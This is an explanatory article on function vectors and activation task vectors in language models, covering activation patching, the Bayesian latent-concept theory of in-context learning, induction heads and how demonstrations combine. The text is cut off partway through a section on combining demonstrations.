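# Function vectors and task vectors as an internal variable for the task

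## In-context learning and the latent concept

In-context learning is a language model's ability to do a task from examples or instructions in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights. Given the text "hot → cold, up → down, big →", a large language model will usually continue with "small", even though the prompt doesn't name the task. If the examples had been "hot → chaud, red → rouge", the same model would have completed "big →" with "grand". Each input-output pair is a demonstration, and the last word, which has no output yet, is the query.

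The demonstrations determine whether the model answers "small" or "grand", so they must affect its internal state by the time it writes the answer. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) asked whether any internal state encodes the task itself. They found a vector, the function vector, that can make the model perform a task such as "antonym" in a prompt with no demonstrations. An older line of theory treats in-context learning as statistical inference, in which the model infers a hidden variable, the latent concept, from the prompt. Whether the function vector is the model's internal copy of that variable depends on how a transformer works and on what the theory claims.

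### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from earlier token positions to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Todd and colleagues did much of their work on GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters and 28 layers of 16 heads each.

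Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each position the residual stream. Every head and every MLP reads from the stream and adds its output back in, so the stream at any depth is the original token vector plus everything the layers have written so far. At the last token of the prompt, in the notation of Todd and colleagues,

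$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, $m_\ell$ is the output of that layer's MLP, and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of its $j$-th attention head. After the last layer the model converts the stream at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

For the antonym prompt, this means that the stream at the final arrow must favour "small", and that attention heads must move information about "big" and the demonstrations to that position. This does not require the model to have a separate representation of "antonym". The influence of the demonstrations could be spread over many heads and layers, with no single vector representing the task.

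The stream also has no preferred axes. Elhage and colleagues point out that applying the same rotation to the stream and to every matrix that reads from it or writes to it would not change the model's behaviour. A single number in a stream vector therefore means little, and interpreting the vector requires looking at directions together with the weights that read them.

A model's weights are the numbers set by training, and they stay the same for every prompt. Its activations, such as the residual stream and the outputs of the heads, are the numbers it computes afresh for each prompt. In-context learning changes only the activations, while fine-tuning changes the weights through further training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example inputs paired with target outputs. A model fine-tuned on enough antonym pairs can answer "small" to "big →" with no examples in the prompt.

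### Activation patching

Researchers identify which activations matter by swapping them between runs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". They run the model on the Louvre prompt (the source) and save its activations. They then run it on the Colosseum prompt (the destination), but replace one activation with its saved counterpart. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries some information about the difference between the two prompts. Repeating the swap for each layer or head shows where the difference matters.

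The choice of prompts determines what the map shows. Using an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt as the source would show where the model represents the language of the text. A pair of prompts ending in "in the city of" and "in the country of" would show where it selects which fact to recall.

To look for a task representation, one can patch activations from a source prompt with correct antonym pairs into a destination prompt with the same words but shuffled outputs, so that no consistent relation is left. If both prompts end in "big", a late activation from the source run may already contain the answer "small", and patching it in would restore that answer even if the activation doesn't represent the task. Ending the source prompt in "fast" removes this explanation, because the source answer is then "slow", and copying it would not restore "small". Todd and colleagues address this problem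 by averaging each head's output over many prompts with different queries.

Patching an activation from a working prompt into a broken one tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching in the other direction tests whether the original activation was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. If either of two heads can supply the task, restoring one repairs the behaviour, but damaging one has no effect because the other still works. If the model needs both heads at once, damaging one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one doesn't repair it. Real models contain backup heads that become active when researchers disable the usual ones, and in one case the backups made up about 70 per cent of the lost contribution. Any patching result also holds only for the kind of prompts used in the experiment.

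### The Bayesian account

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, suppose that each training document is generated from a latent concept θ, drawn at random from a prior distribution p(θ). A hidden Markov model, which moves through unobserved states and emits a token at each one, then generates the text, with θ setting the probabilities of moving between states. Their example of a concept is the short biography, which usually goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A language model predicts the next token in such documents better if it infers the concept from the first few sentences. It can make the same inference from a prompt such as "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was", where the examples share a concept and the answer is "Polish".

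In symbols, with x for the query and y for the output,

$$p(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(y \mid \theta, x)\; p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})\; d\theta$$

The factor p(θ | prompt) is the posterior, the probability of each concept given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to the prior p(θ) times the likelihood p(prompt | θ), which measures how well the concept accounts for the text. The factor p(y | θ, x) is the task itself. If θ is "write the antonym" and x is "big", most of the probability is on "small". The integral averages the predictions under all the concepts, weighting each by its concept's posterior probability. As demonstrations accumulate and the posterior concentrates on one concept, the average approaches the prediction under that concept alone.

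Xie and colleagues keep the whole prompt inside the first factor. *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses the shorter form above, which adds the assumption that demonstrations affect the answer only through θ. That assumption makes an internal counterpart of θ attractive, because if the posterior sums up everything the demonstrations contribute, one internal state could stand in for all of them.

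The main theorem deals with an awkward fact about prompts, which is that they look unlike training documents. In a biography "German" is rarely followed by "Mahatma Gandhi", so every join between examples adds noise to the inference. Let θ* be the concept behind the prompt. The proof compares each rival θ with θ* through the average log-likelihood ratio per example,

$$r_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n} \log \frac{p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta)}{p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta^*)}$$

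After n examples, the rival's weight relative to θ*, ignoring the prior, is $e^{\,n r_n(\theta)}$. If $r_n$ settles at a negative value, that weight shrinks exponentially. Xie and colleagues show that this happens when the KL divergence between the rival's token predictions and those of θ*, summed over the tokens of one example, exceeds the error from the joins. When this holds for every rival, the model's most probable answer becomes the best possible one as n goes to infinity. When it fails for some rivals, they are so close to θ* that confusing them with it adds little error, and under further conditions the bound on the extra error is roughly inversely proportional to the length of an example.

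The result depends on two strong assumptions, that the model has fitted the training distribution exactly and that θ* is among the concepts in the training data. Xie and colleagues tested the theory on about ten million tokens of synthetic text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of demonstrations. Accuracy did not improve with either when the training text came from a single concept, and in-context learning also failed on prompts built from concepts absent from training.

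Large models are less confined to tasks from their training text. A Stanford AI Lab post explaining the theory also reports a test in which GPT-3 learned, almost perfectly, to map sports to animals and vegetables to sports, a task unlikely to occur in that text. The post suggests that a concept may combine several variables, so a new task can be a new combination of familiar ones. This is plausible, but it makes the family of concepts much larger and the theory harder to refute.

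The same post defines "concept" broadly to cover the typical words of a document, its format and the relation between inputs and outputs. In the experiments it describes, on twelve models, replacing the correct outputs in the demonstrations with random ones from the same label set hardly lowered accuracy, while replacing the input sentences with unrelated text lowered it by up to 16 percentage points. On the Bayesian reading, the format and the inputs are also evidence, and are often enough to identify a task the model already knows. But then θ for the prompt about hot and cold includes more than "antonym", and may include the arrows.

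The theorem describes the predictions of any system that has fitted the data, with or without residual streams or attention heads. Xie and colleagues trained LSTMs, an older type of network with no attention heads, on the same synthetic text, and these did better than the transformers, with 95.8 per cent accuracy against 60.2 to 84.7 on the smallest vocabulary. The theorem does not establish where θ is stored, or whether it is stored at all. A table listing the right answer for every possible prompt would satisfy the equation without containing θ.

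Good predictions also don't show that a model has worked out the concept. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) gave four models 100 or 200 labelled examples, enough to leave only one possible rule. The models predicted new cases with an accuracy of 0.67 to 0.83. When the researchers asked the models for the rule and applied it to the same cases, accuracy dropped to between 0.50 and 0.63, where 0.50 is chance. The stated rules never named exactly the right set of relevant attributes. A model may well use a state that it cannot put into words, so these results don't rule out an internal counterpart to the concept.

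Researchers also disagree about how Bayesian the predictions of large models are. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that models shown flips of a biased coin broadly update as Bayes' rule requires, and attributed most deviations to poor priors. In a similar test in *BayesBench* (2026), predictions moved in the right direction over 100 flips, but those of smaller models stayed too close to the middle and larger models often became far too confident. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) argues that it is not. According to the summary in *AutoElicit* (2024), this is because language models violate the martingale property, which any Bayesian learner must satisfy when the order of the data carries no information. Before seeing the next observation, such a learner expects no change in its forecast on average.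 The exact posterior is therefore an idealisation that an internal state could at best approximate.

### A two-task example

To see what following a posterior involves, suppose that a model considers only two tasks: "antonym", giving the opposite of a word, and "association", giving a word that often goes with it. Association is more common in the training text, so the prior is 0.2 for antonym and 0.8 for association. The pair "hot → cold" fits both tasks, but people also associate "hot" with "dog" and "water". If the antonym task produces the opposite with probability 0.8 and the association task does so with probability 0.2, each demonstration of this kind favours antonym by 4 to 1.

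Odds make the arithmetic easy. The prior odds on antonym are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25, and every demonstration multiplies them by 4.

| Demonstrations | Odds on antonym | Posterior on antonym | Log-odds | Probability of "small" for "big" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 | −1.39 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 16 | 0.94 | 2.77 | 0.76 |

The posterior rises by 0.3, 0.3 and then 0.14, while the log posterior odds rise by 1.39 each time. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) use this logarithmic form in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, where the log posterior odds are the log prior odds plus the log-likelihood ratio of the evidence. After two demonstrations for antonym, a third that favours association by 4 to 1 lowers the posterior from 0.8 back to 0.5.

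An outside observer can see only the last column, which differs from the posterior. It is the average given by the integral, 0.8 times the posterior on antonym plus 0.2 times the posterior on association, so it can't exceed 0.8 even if the posterior on antonym reaches 1. The observer also can't separate the prior from the evidence using behaviour alone. A model with a prior of 0.5 on antonym reaches a posterior of 0.8 after one demonstration, and a model with a prior of 0.2 reaches the same posterior after two.

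### Five tests for an internal counterpart

An internal state that deserves to count as the model's θ should pass five tests.

1. It causes the task behaviour. Inserting the antonym state into a run without antonym demonstrations makes the model produce opposites, and taking it out of a run with them stops it.
2. It moves with the evidence as a posterior does. In the example, a fixed readout of the state gives 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.94, or the matching log-odds, and falls back when a demonstration points to association.
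3. It is the same however the task is presented, whether as a list with arrows, as sentences like "the opposite of hot is cold", or as an instruction to write the opposite.
4. It is unique up to a stated equivalence. Two sound methods of extraction arrive at the same object, apart from differences such as a rotation that change nothing in the model's behaviour.
5. Fine-tuning on the task acts through it. Training on antonym pairs moves the model into the state that demonstrations would have produced, and blocking that state undoes the effect of the training.

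Similar lists of criteria exist for other kinds of internal representation. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) requires a model's belief to be accurate, coherent, uniform across domains and used by the model, and holds that neither accuracy nor coherence is enough alone. Harding's criteria, discussed in *Representation in large language models* (2025), also require that the system use the information in an activation to perform its task.

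Use is required because a state can track a quantity without affecting the model's output. A speedometer tracks a car's speed, but moving its needle by hand does not make the car go faster. The usual tool for finding information in activations is the probe, a small classifier trained to read some property from them, and *Amnesic Probing* (2020) cites work in which probes recovered linguistic properties that the model did not need for its task. A state could thus track the values 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.94 accurately in a part of the stream that no later layer reads.

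A state can also cause the behaviour without tracking the exact value of the posterior. For example, a switch might stay off while the posterior on antonym is below 0.5 and turn fully on above it. Patching the switch would make the model start or stop producing opposites, but the switch would be in the same position at 0.8 and at 0.94. Patching can also mislead about where the model holds a variable. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes an illusion in which patching a chosen direction changes the output as expected, although the model does not normally hold the variable there.

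Neither result carries over to other presentations of the task. A vector taken from lists with arrows may work perfectly on such lists, while an instruction to write the opposite reaches the same answers through other heads. A vector that is stable across formats also need not be unique. If the model keeps two copies of the task state and either one is enough, both may be present in every format, and two researchers can each find one of them and disagree about which is θ. Adding a component that later layers ignore to a good vector also produces a vector that points in a different direction but works just as well in every format. Finally, a unique vector may have no causal effect, since a probe can have exactly one best solution and still read from a part of the residual stream that doesn't affect the output.

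Fine-tuning can change either factor of the equation. Jiang and colleagues argue that when a fine-tuned model loses an old skill, the main cause is a shift in which θ the model infers from the input, while the function for the old task survives. Learning a new skill may work differently, and the model's outputs alone may not show which factor changed. In the two-task example, training might raise the prior on antonym from 0.2 to 0.8, which lifts the probability of "small" from 0.32 to 0.68 before any demonstration. It might instead leave the prior at 0.2 and alter the association task until it answers "small" with probability 0.65, which also gives 0.68. A state that encodes the posterior would change in the first case but not in the second.

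## Extracting a task vector from activations

These tests require a candidate state, and two research groups independently each proposed one in 2023. Both used the residual stream at the last token of a prompt with demonstrations. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson) took the whole stream at one layer, while Todd and colleagues took only what a few attention heads add to the stream.

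### One hidden state from one prompt

Hendel and colleagues suppose that in-context learning has two steps. The model first turns the demonstrations S into a vector θ(S), and then applies the rule that θ specifies to the query x. In symbols,

$$T([S, x]) = f(x;\, \theta(S))$$

where T is the model run on the whole prompt and f is the same model run on the query alone, with θ inserted. An ordinary run can't test this equation, for two reasons. The state at the final arrow has access to the query, so it may already contain the answer. The later layers also have access to the demonstrations, so they may not need θ. The procedure removes both problems.

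1. Write a prompt with demonstrations, such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green", and end it with a dummy query, "Plum →".
2. Run the model and save the residual stream at the final arrow after layer L. This is the activation task vector.
3. Run the model on "Corn →" with no demonstrations, and replace the stream at the arrow after layer L with the saved vector.
4. Let the remaining layers finish, and check whether the answer is "Yellow".

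The replacement deletes any information about "Corn" stored at the arrow's position, but later layers can still read the word from its own position. Hendel and colleagues tried different values of L on a development set and kept the best, which was an intermediate layer in every model.

Across seven models and 18 tasks, all with one-token answers, the procedure kept about 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy that the models reached with demonstrations. Without demonstrations or a vector, they reached only 10 to 20 per cent. In LLaMA 13B, accuracy on antonyms was 0.74 with the vector, 0.80 with demonstrations and 0.19 with neither. The vector did better than demonstrations at giving the next letter of the alphabet (1.00 against 0.94) but worse at giving the previous letter (0.34 against 0.50).

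A further experiment left the demonstrations in place and inserted a vector for a different task. When the demonstrations turned verbs into the past tense and the vector was for the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form 95 per cent of the time. When the demonstrations gave the next letter and the vector was for capitalisation, the model capitalised 77 per cent of the time. Inserting the vector also deletes whatever the demonstrations had already contributed to the state it replaces, so the experiment mainly shows that the later layers seldom recover the original task from the demonstrations.

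Vectors from different demonstrations and dummy queries were closer together when they came from the same task. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the task vector is a linear combination of the separate demonstrations. Ilharco and colleagues had already used "task vector" for a difference between weights, so "activation task vector" is the clearer term here.

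A related method from the same year, the in-context vectors of Liu, Xing and Zou, also works with whole layers. *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning* (Saglam, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as taking differences between layer activations and keeping their first principal component, the direction in which they vary most.

### A sum of attention heads

Todd and colleagues first tried a similar method, averaging the hidden state at the last token over many antonym prompts. They added this average to layer 12 of GPT-J while the model processed a word with no demonstrations, and the model produced the word's opposite 24.3 per cent of the time. To get a stronger effect, they turned to the attention heads.

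1. For each task t, collect 100 prompts with ten correct demonstrations each, all of which the model answers correctly. Record the output of every head at the last token and average it over the prompts. The mean for head j of layer ℓ is $\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$.
2. Shuffle the outputs in other prompts for the task, so that "hot" may stand next to "down". Call such a prompt $\tilde p$.
3. Run the model on $\tilde p$, replace the output of one head with its mean, and measure the change in the probability of the correct answer y. This is the head's causal indirect effect:

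$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

4. Average the effect over 25 shuffled prompts for each of 18 tasks. This gives the head's average indirect effect.
5. Keep the heads with the largest average effect. In GPT-J these are 10 of 448.
6. Add up the mean outputs of those heads for the task. The sum is the function vector, $v_t = \sum \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$. Add it to the residual stream at the last token about one third of the way through the model, which is layer 9 in GPT-J.

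If replacing one head raises the probability of "small" from 0.10 to 0.15, its causal indirect effect is 0.05. The strongest head in GPT-J has an average effect of about that size. Todd and colleagues use the same ten heads for every task, and only the heads' mean outputs differ. These heads attend mostly to the outputs in the demonstrations, such as "cold" and "down". They chose ten because adding more heads brought little further gain for most tasks, and they used 100 heads in Llama 2 70B. Scoring heads one at a time can miss heads that matter only in combination.

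The accuracies below are averages over six tasks, on queries with no demonstrations.

| Model | No vector | Layer average | Function vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 5.5% | 9.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 6.7% | not tested | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 8.2% | not tested | 83.8% |

These figures cover only queries that the model already answers correctly with ten demonstrations, so a score of 57.5 per cent means that the model with the vector answered a little over half of those queries correctly. Dropping this restriction lowered accuracy only slightly, on a few tasks. The function vector raised GPT-J's accuracy from 39.1 to 90.8 per cent in prompts with shuffled outputs, where the model can still pick up the format and the kind of answer.

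On 34 further tasks, adding the vector to a prompt with no demonstrations gave an accuracy of 46.1 per cent in GPT-J and 74.2 per cent in Llama 2 70B. In GPT-J, the vector had little effect on several tasks, including synonyms, sentiment and matching athletes to their sports.

Todd and colleagues got the 9.5 per cent score by adding a layer's average state to the existing one at a preset depth. Hendel and colleagues, who also tested GPT-J, succeeded by replacing the existing state at the best layer they could find. Because the interventions differ, a low score for adding a hidden state doesn't show that the state lacks information about the task.

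The function vector also works in ordinary sentences. After 'The word "x", means', GPT-J produced an antonym of x within five tokens 1.5 per cent of the time without the antonym vector and 55.2 per cent of the time with it. The English–French vector sometimes made the model write the rest of the passage in French, so it had captured more than single-word translation. A vector that works in a new context can still depend on prompt format, since *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) found that the heads with causal effects are mostly different from the heads whose representations stay the same across formats.

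### More than a list of likely answers

A function vector might only make a task's possible answers more likely. The vector for capital cities, for example, could make the names of all capitals more likely and leave the model to pick the one that best fits the query. Todd and colleagues tested this by decoding each vector into words, using the conversion that the model applies to its last layer. The capital-city vector gave "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", as this explanation predicts, but the antonym vector gave words such as "lesser", "counterpart" and "negate", and the English–French vector gave meaningless fragments.

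"Function Vectors in Large Language Models" also tested new vectors built to decode to the same words as the originals. On antonyms, the model was right 48.2 per cent of the time with the original vector, 4.8 per cent with a vector that matched its top 100 words, and 39.6 per cent with one that matched it across the whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. On capitals, accuracy fell from 83.2 per cent to 58.1 per cent with the top-100 match and 29.0 per cent with the full match. The decoded words therefore account for at most part of the effect.

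Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, found the same in newer models. Nadaf extracted vectors from Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral models by subtracting the mean state without demonstrations from the mean state with them. Even vectors that produced the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time decoded to incoherent lists of tokens. Hendel and colleagues had more readable results in LLaMA 13B, where the vector for French-to-English translation decoded partly to "English" and "translate", although neither word was in the prompt. In GPT-J, the vector for the same task gave "other", "name" and "the".

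Antonyms also rule out the idea that the vector is a fixed step from one word to another. Suppose that adding v to the representation of "big" gave "small". Since the opposite of "small" is "big", adding v again would have to lead back:

$$\text{big} + v = \text{small}, \qquad \text{small} + v = \text{big} \quad\Rightarrow\quad 2v = 0$$

The same antonym vector works in both directions. Simple addition can't explain this, because the offset from a word to its antonym is the negative of the offset back, so the layers after the insertion must combine the vector with the query. The words a vector promotes also depend on the query. With the capital-city vector and "Syria", the log-probability of "Damascus" rose by 4.9 and that of "London" by 2.2. With "South Africa", the largest rise was 4.7, for the first part of "Pretoria".

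Todd and colleagues drew the same conclusion from the effect of depth. Function vectors worked best in the early and middle layers, and their effect dropped sharply about two thirds of the way through the model. In Llama 2 70B, the drop came after layer 48 of 80. If a function vector only made certain words more likely, it should work at any depth, because the residual stream would carry it to the output. The drop suggests that the vector starts a computation that needs enough later layers to carry it out.

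If function vectors represent procedures, it may be possible to combine them. Todd and colleagues used tasks on lists of words to test this. From the vectors for copying the first item, copying the last item and naming the capital of the first item, they computed a vector for naming the capital of the last:

$$v_{\text{last capital}} = v_{\text{last copy}} + v_{\text{first capital}} - v_{\text{first copy}}$$

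In GPT-J, this composed vector was right 60 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for the vector extracted directly from demonstrations of the task and 32 per cent for the demonstrations themselves. When the task was to translate the last item into French, the composed vector scored only 6 per cent, against 45 per cent for demonstrations. In Llama 2 70B, the French scores were 17 and 84 per cent. Choosing a word and transforming it are therefore separable parts of the vector for some tasks, but not in general.

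### Function-vector heads and induction heads

An older explanation of in-context learning relies on induction heads. When a token has already appeared in the text, an induction head attends to the token that followed it and makes the model more likely to repeat that token. After "hot → cold, up → down, hot →", it would favour "cold". If the prompt ended with "big →" instead, copying alone couldn't produce "small", because "small" isn't in the prompt. Still, three of the ten heads that Todd and colleagues selected in GPT-J also scored highly on a standard test for induction heads.

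Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters to find out which kind matters more. They took the top 2 per cent of heads by each score. The two groups shared no heads in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent in the other five. The scores were still correlated, and in most models function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

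This correlation can mislead an experiment, because disabling the best induction heads also disables some heads that carry the function vector. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran their ablations twice. When they ablated heads chosen by one score, the second run spared any head in the top 2 per cent for the other. They disabled between 1 and 20 per cent of heads by replacing each head's output with its average over a set of tasks, which removes the differences between tasks. They scored the heads on 26 tasks and measured accuracy on 19 others, using 100 ten-demonstration prompts per task.

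Without the control, disabling induction heads hurt accuracy more than disabling random heads. With the control, in models above one billion parameters, it hurt accuracy about as much as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially, and the gap between the effects of disabling function-vector heads and induction heads widened with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two effects were similar.

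Earlier studies had credited induction heads partly because they used a different measure, how much a model's predictions improve between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. On that measure, induction heads mattered more in models above 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank with scale.

In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that made the opposite change. They suggest that induction is a simpler mechanism from which the function-vector mechanism develops, but they haven't tested whether a model without induction heads would still develop function vectors.

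These ablations are evidence that the heads are necessary for the task, which inserting a vector can't provide. They don't show that the function vector itself is necessary, because a head may carry other information besides its share of the vector.

### Finding the heads more cheaply

Patching every head is slow because the original procedure needs 448 patched runs for each shuffled prompt in GPT-J, or about 200,000 for 25 prompts in each of 18 tasks. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of all these patches without running each one. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compared the two methods in Llama 3.1 70B and found that they agreed strongly on the size of the effects and on which heads had the largest.

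*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) selects heads from a single forward pass, without patching. Its method subtracts a baseline from each head's output and ranks the heads by what is left. Without the subtraction, the method selects heads whose outputs are large for reasons unrelated to the task, and accuracy on capital cities falls to zero.

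In *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*, Pham, Segeler and colleagues (2026) selected heads for instruction vectors using layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces an output back to the components responsible for it. This improved both speed and accuracy. Distributing the intervention also worked better than adding a single combined vector. In a similar comparison in GPT-J, Todd and colleagues found that adding each head's mean at its own layer did about as well on average as adding the sum at one layer.

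### Vectors found by optimisation

A task vector can also be trained directly instead of extracted from demonstrations. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) adds a vector to the residual stream while the model processes queries with known answers, and adjusts it by gradient descent to make the correct answers as likely as possible. The model's weights stay fixed. In Llama 3.1 8B, these learned vectors did better than both kinds of extracted vector at every layer, and when inserted at early layers they matched or beat eight demonstrations. On SST-2, a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative, a single learned vector reached 92.9 per cent accuracy. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that makes small additions to the weights, reached 91.6 per cent with twice as many trained parameters.

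Saglam and colleagues keep the mean outputs of the attention heads, as in a function vector, but learn a weight for each one. They did this partly because function vectors and in-context vectors failed on numerical tasks, where a small transformer has to infer a function such as $f(x) = w^\top x$ from examples. When the prompt was longer than any in training, the model's predictions got worse, and neither kind of vector restored their accuracy.

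Learned vectors complicate the argument from depth. Yang and colleagues found that their learned vectors still had some effect in late layers, where extracted vectors do almost nothing. The late layers can therefore use a suitable vector, and the sharp drop that Todd and colleagues found is partly due to the vectors they used. Yang and colleagues also found that the later layers transform an inserted vector in a largely linear way. These layers rotate a vector inserted early towards the words relevant to the task, and mostly rescale one inserted late. A purely linear transformation can't fully explain how the model produces antonyms, because it would promote the same words whatever the query.

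A learned vector's success is also weaker evidence about how the model normally works. Gradient descent looks for any vector that produces the right answers, and the model may not form that vector itself when it reads demonstrations. Learned vectors even work when added at the fourth token of a query, where extracted vectors do poorly.

Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, hold the vector to a stricter standard than accuracy. They start from the Bayesian equation and put the task vector in the place of θ. If the vector stands in for the demonstrations, the model should give every possible answer the same probability with either. They measure the discrepancy by the KL divergence, averaged over queries:

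$$d_{\text{NTP}} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{demonstrations}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,P_{\text{vector}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Across four existing methods, a smaller discrepancy went with higher accuracy, and most of the correlations were stronger than 0.6.

They then designed a vector to make the discrepancy small. For 256 unlabelled queries, they record the final-layer state at the last token with 30 demonstrations, $h_{\text{icl}}$, and without any, $h_{\text{zs}}$. The difference is what the demonstrations added. A matrix W then predicts this difference from the state without demonstrations:

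$$W^* = \arg\min_W \sum_j \big\| h_{\text{icl}}(x_j) - h_{\text{zs}}(x_j) - W h_{\text{zs}}(x_j) \big\|^2 + \lambda \|W\|^2$$

The last term keeps the entries of W small. This is ridge regression, which has an exact solution, so the method needs no gradient descent. For a new query x, the vector is $v = W^* h_{\text{zs}}(x)$. The table gives average accuracies on eight text classification benchmarks.

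| Method | LLaMA 2 13B | LLaMA 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 59.2% | 63.5% |
| Function vector | 60.0% | 66.8% |
| Activation task vector | 69.4% | 70.8% |
| Linear map (Kwon and colleagues) | 79.5% | 75.5% |
| 30 demonstrations | 83.0% | 82.7% |

The function vector hardly helps with classification, though it works for antonyms and capitals. Classification may depend more on details of the demonstrations, such as which labels are allowed and where the boundary between them lies, and a sum of a few mean outputs may lose those details.

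The linear map comes much closer to reproducing the effect of the demonstrations, but it is a poor candidate for θ. In the Bayesian equation, θ identifies the task and the query enters separately, whereas the vector the map produces changes with every query. Only the matrix W stays the same, and it has millions of entries. The map also acts on the final layer, after the model has finished nearly all its computation, so it could reproduce the demonstrations' effect on the output without reproducing the state that caused it.

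### What a successful insertion shows

*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as formed if the model's accuracy with the vector is close to its accuracy with demonstrations and above its accuracy with the query alone. Activation task vectors meet this standard on many short word tasks, and so do function vectors in Llama 2 70B. Together with Yin and Steinhardt's ablations, these results are good evidence that the vectors play a causal role. They show that the vector is sufficient to trigger a procedure the model already has. To be the latent concept, the vector would also have to be the variable that the model itself infers and uses.

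The model must already contain the procedure, because a few thousand numbers with no information about Syria can't supply the name "Damascus". Nadaf's results fit this. Across tasks, a steered model's accuracy correlated at 0.72 to 0.87 with its accuracy before steering. When the task was to name a word's category, such as "animal" for "dog", the same method reached 90 per cent in Gemma 2 9B and 9 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B. Easy tasks would produce some correlation in any case, but we would expect this pattern if vectors mainly redirect existing abilities.

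A function vector could trigger a procedure without being the variable that controls it. The words "write the opposite of" in a prompt also make a model produce antonyms, but the model represents the task only later, after inferring it from those words. A function vector inserted at layer 9 could likewise serve as strong evidence for "antonym", from which the next few layers compute the task.

GPT-J's function vector is the sum of the mean outputs of ten attention heads. One of these heads is in layer 24, but the procedure adds its mean output at layer 9, long before the model would compute it. The full function vector is therefore not a state that occurs at layer 9 in an ordinary run. Adding each head's mean output at its own layer works about as well, so the heads do appear to carry information about the task, but the single sum is partly a product of the method.

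*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) examines a case where the relevant variable is easier to identify. It uses a model adapted to track which of eight states a sequence has reached, and tests whether adding a function vector writes the new state directly into the place where the model stores it. Vectors from demonstration prompts transferred poorly to the sequences the model normally works on, so the researchers had to estimate new ones from 1,024 of those sequences and add them at eight times their original size.

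Insertion experiments also test only one extreme of the posterior. In the two-task example, ten demonstrations would raise the odds of the antonym task to about 262,000 to 1. Todd and colleagues average over ten-demonstration prompts, excluding prompts the model gets wrong. Their vector therefore represents near certainty about the task, and it would work equally well whether or not the model has any state for a posterior of 0.5 or 0.8.

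## How demonstrations combine into one vector

Todd and colleagues averaged their function vector over 100 prompts, so it doesn't show how a single prompt produces one. The attention heads it is built from attend mostly to the outputs in the demonstrations, so each demonstration could contribute its own part. Wang, Wang and colleagues (*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, 2026) tested whether these parts simply add up.

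### One part per demonstration

Wang and colleagues studied ten tasks in six models of the Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families. For each prompt, they summed the outputs of the function-vector heads at the last token, which gave a function vector v for that prompt alone. They then ran the prompt again, but let the last token attend only to demonstration i and the query. The same heads now produced a vector $v_i$ based on that one demonstration. After doing this for all n demonstrations, they fitted

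$$v \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, v_i$$

with the same weights $w_i$ for every prompt in a batch. The weight $w_2$ therefore describes what the second demonstration contributes in general, whatever its words are.

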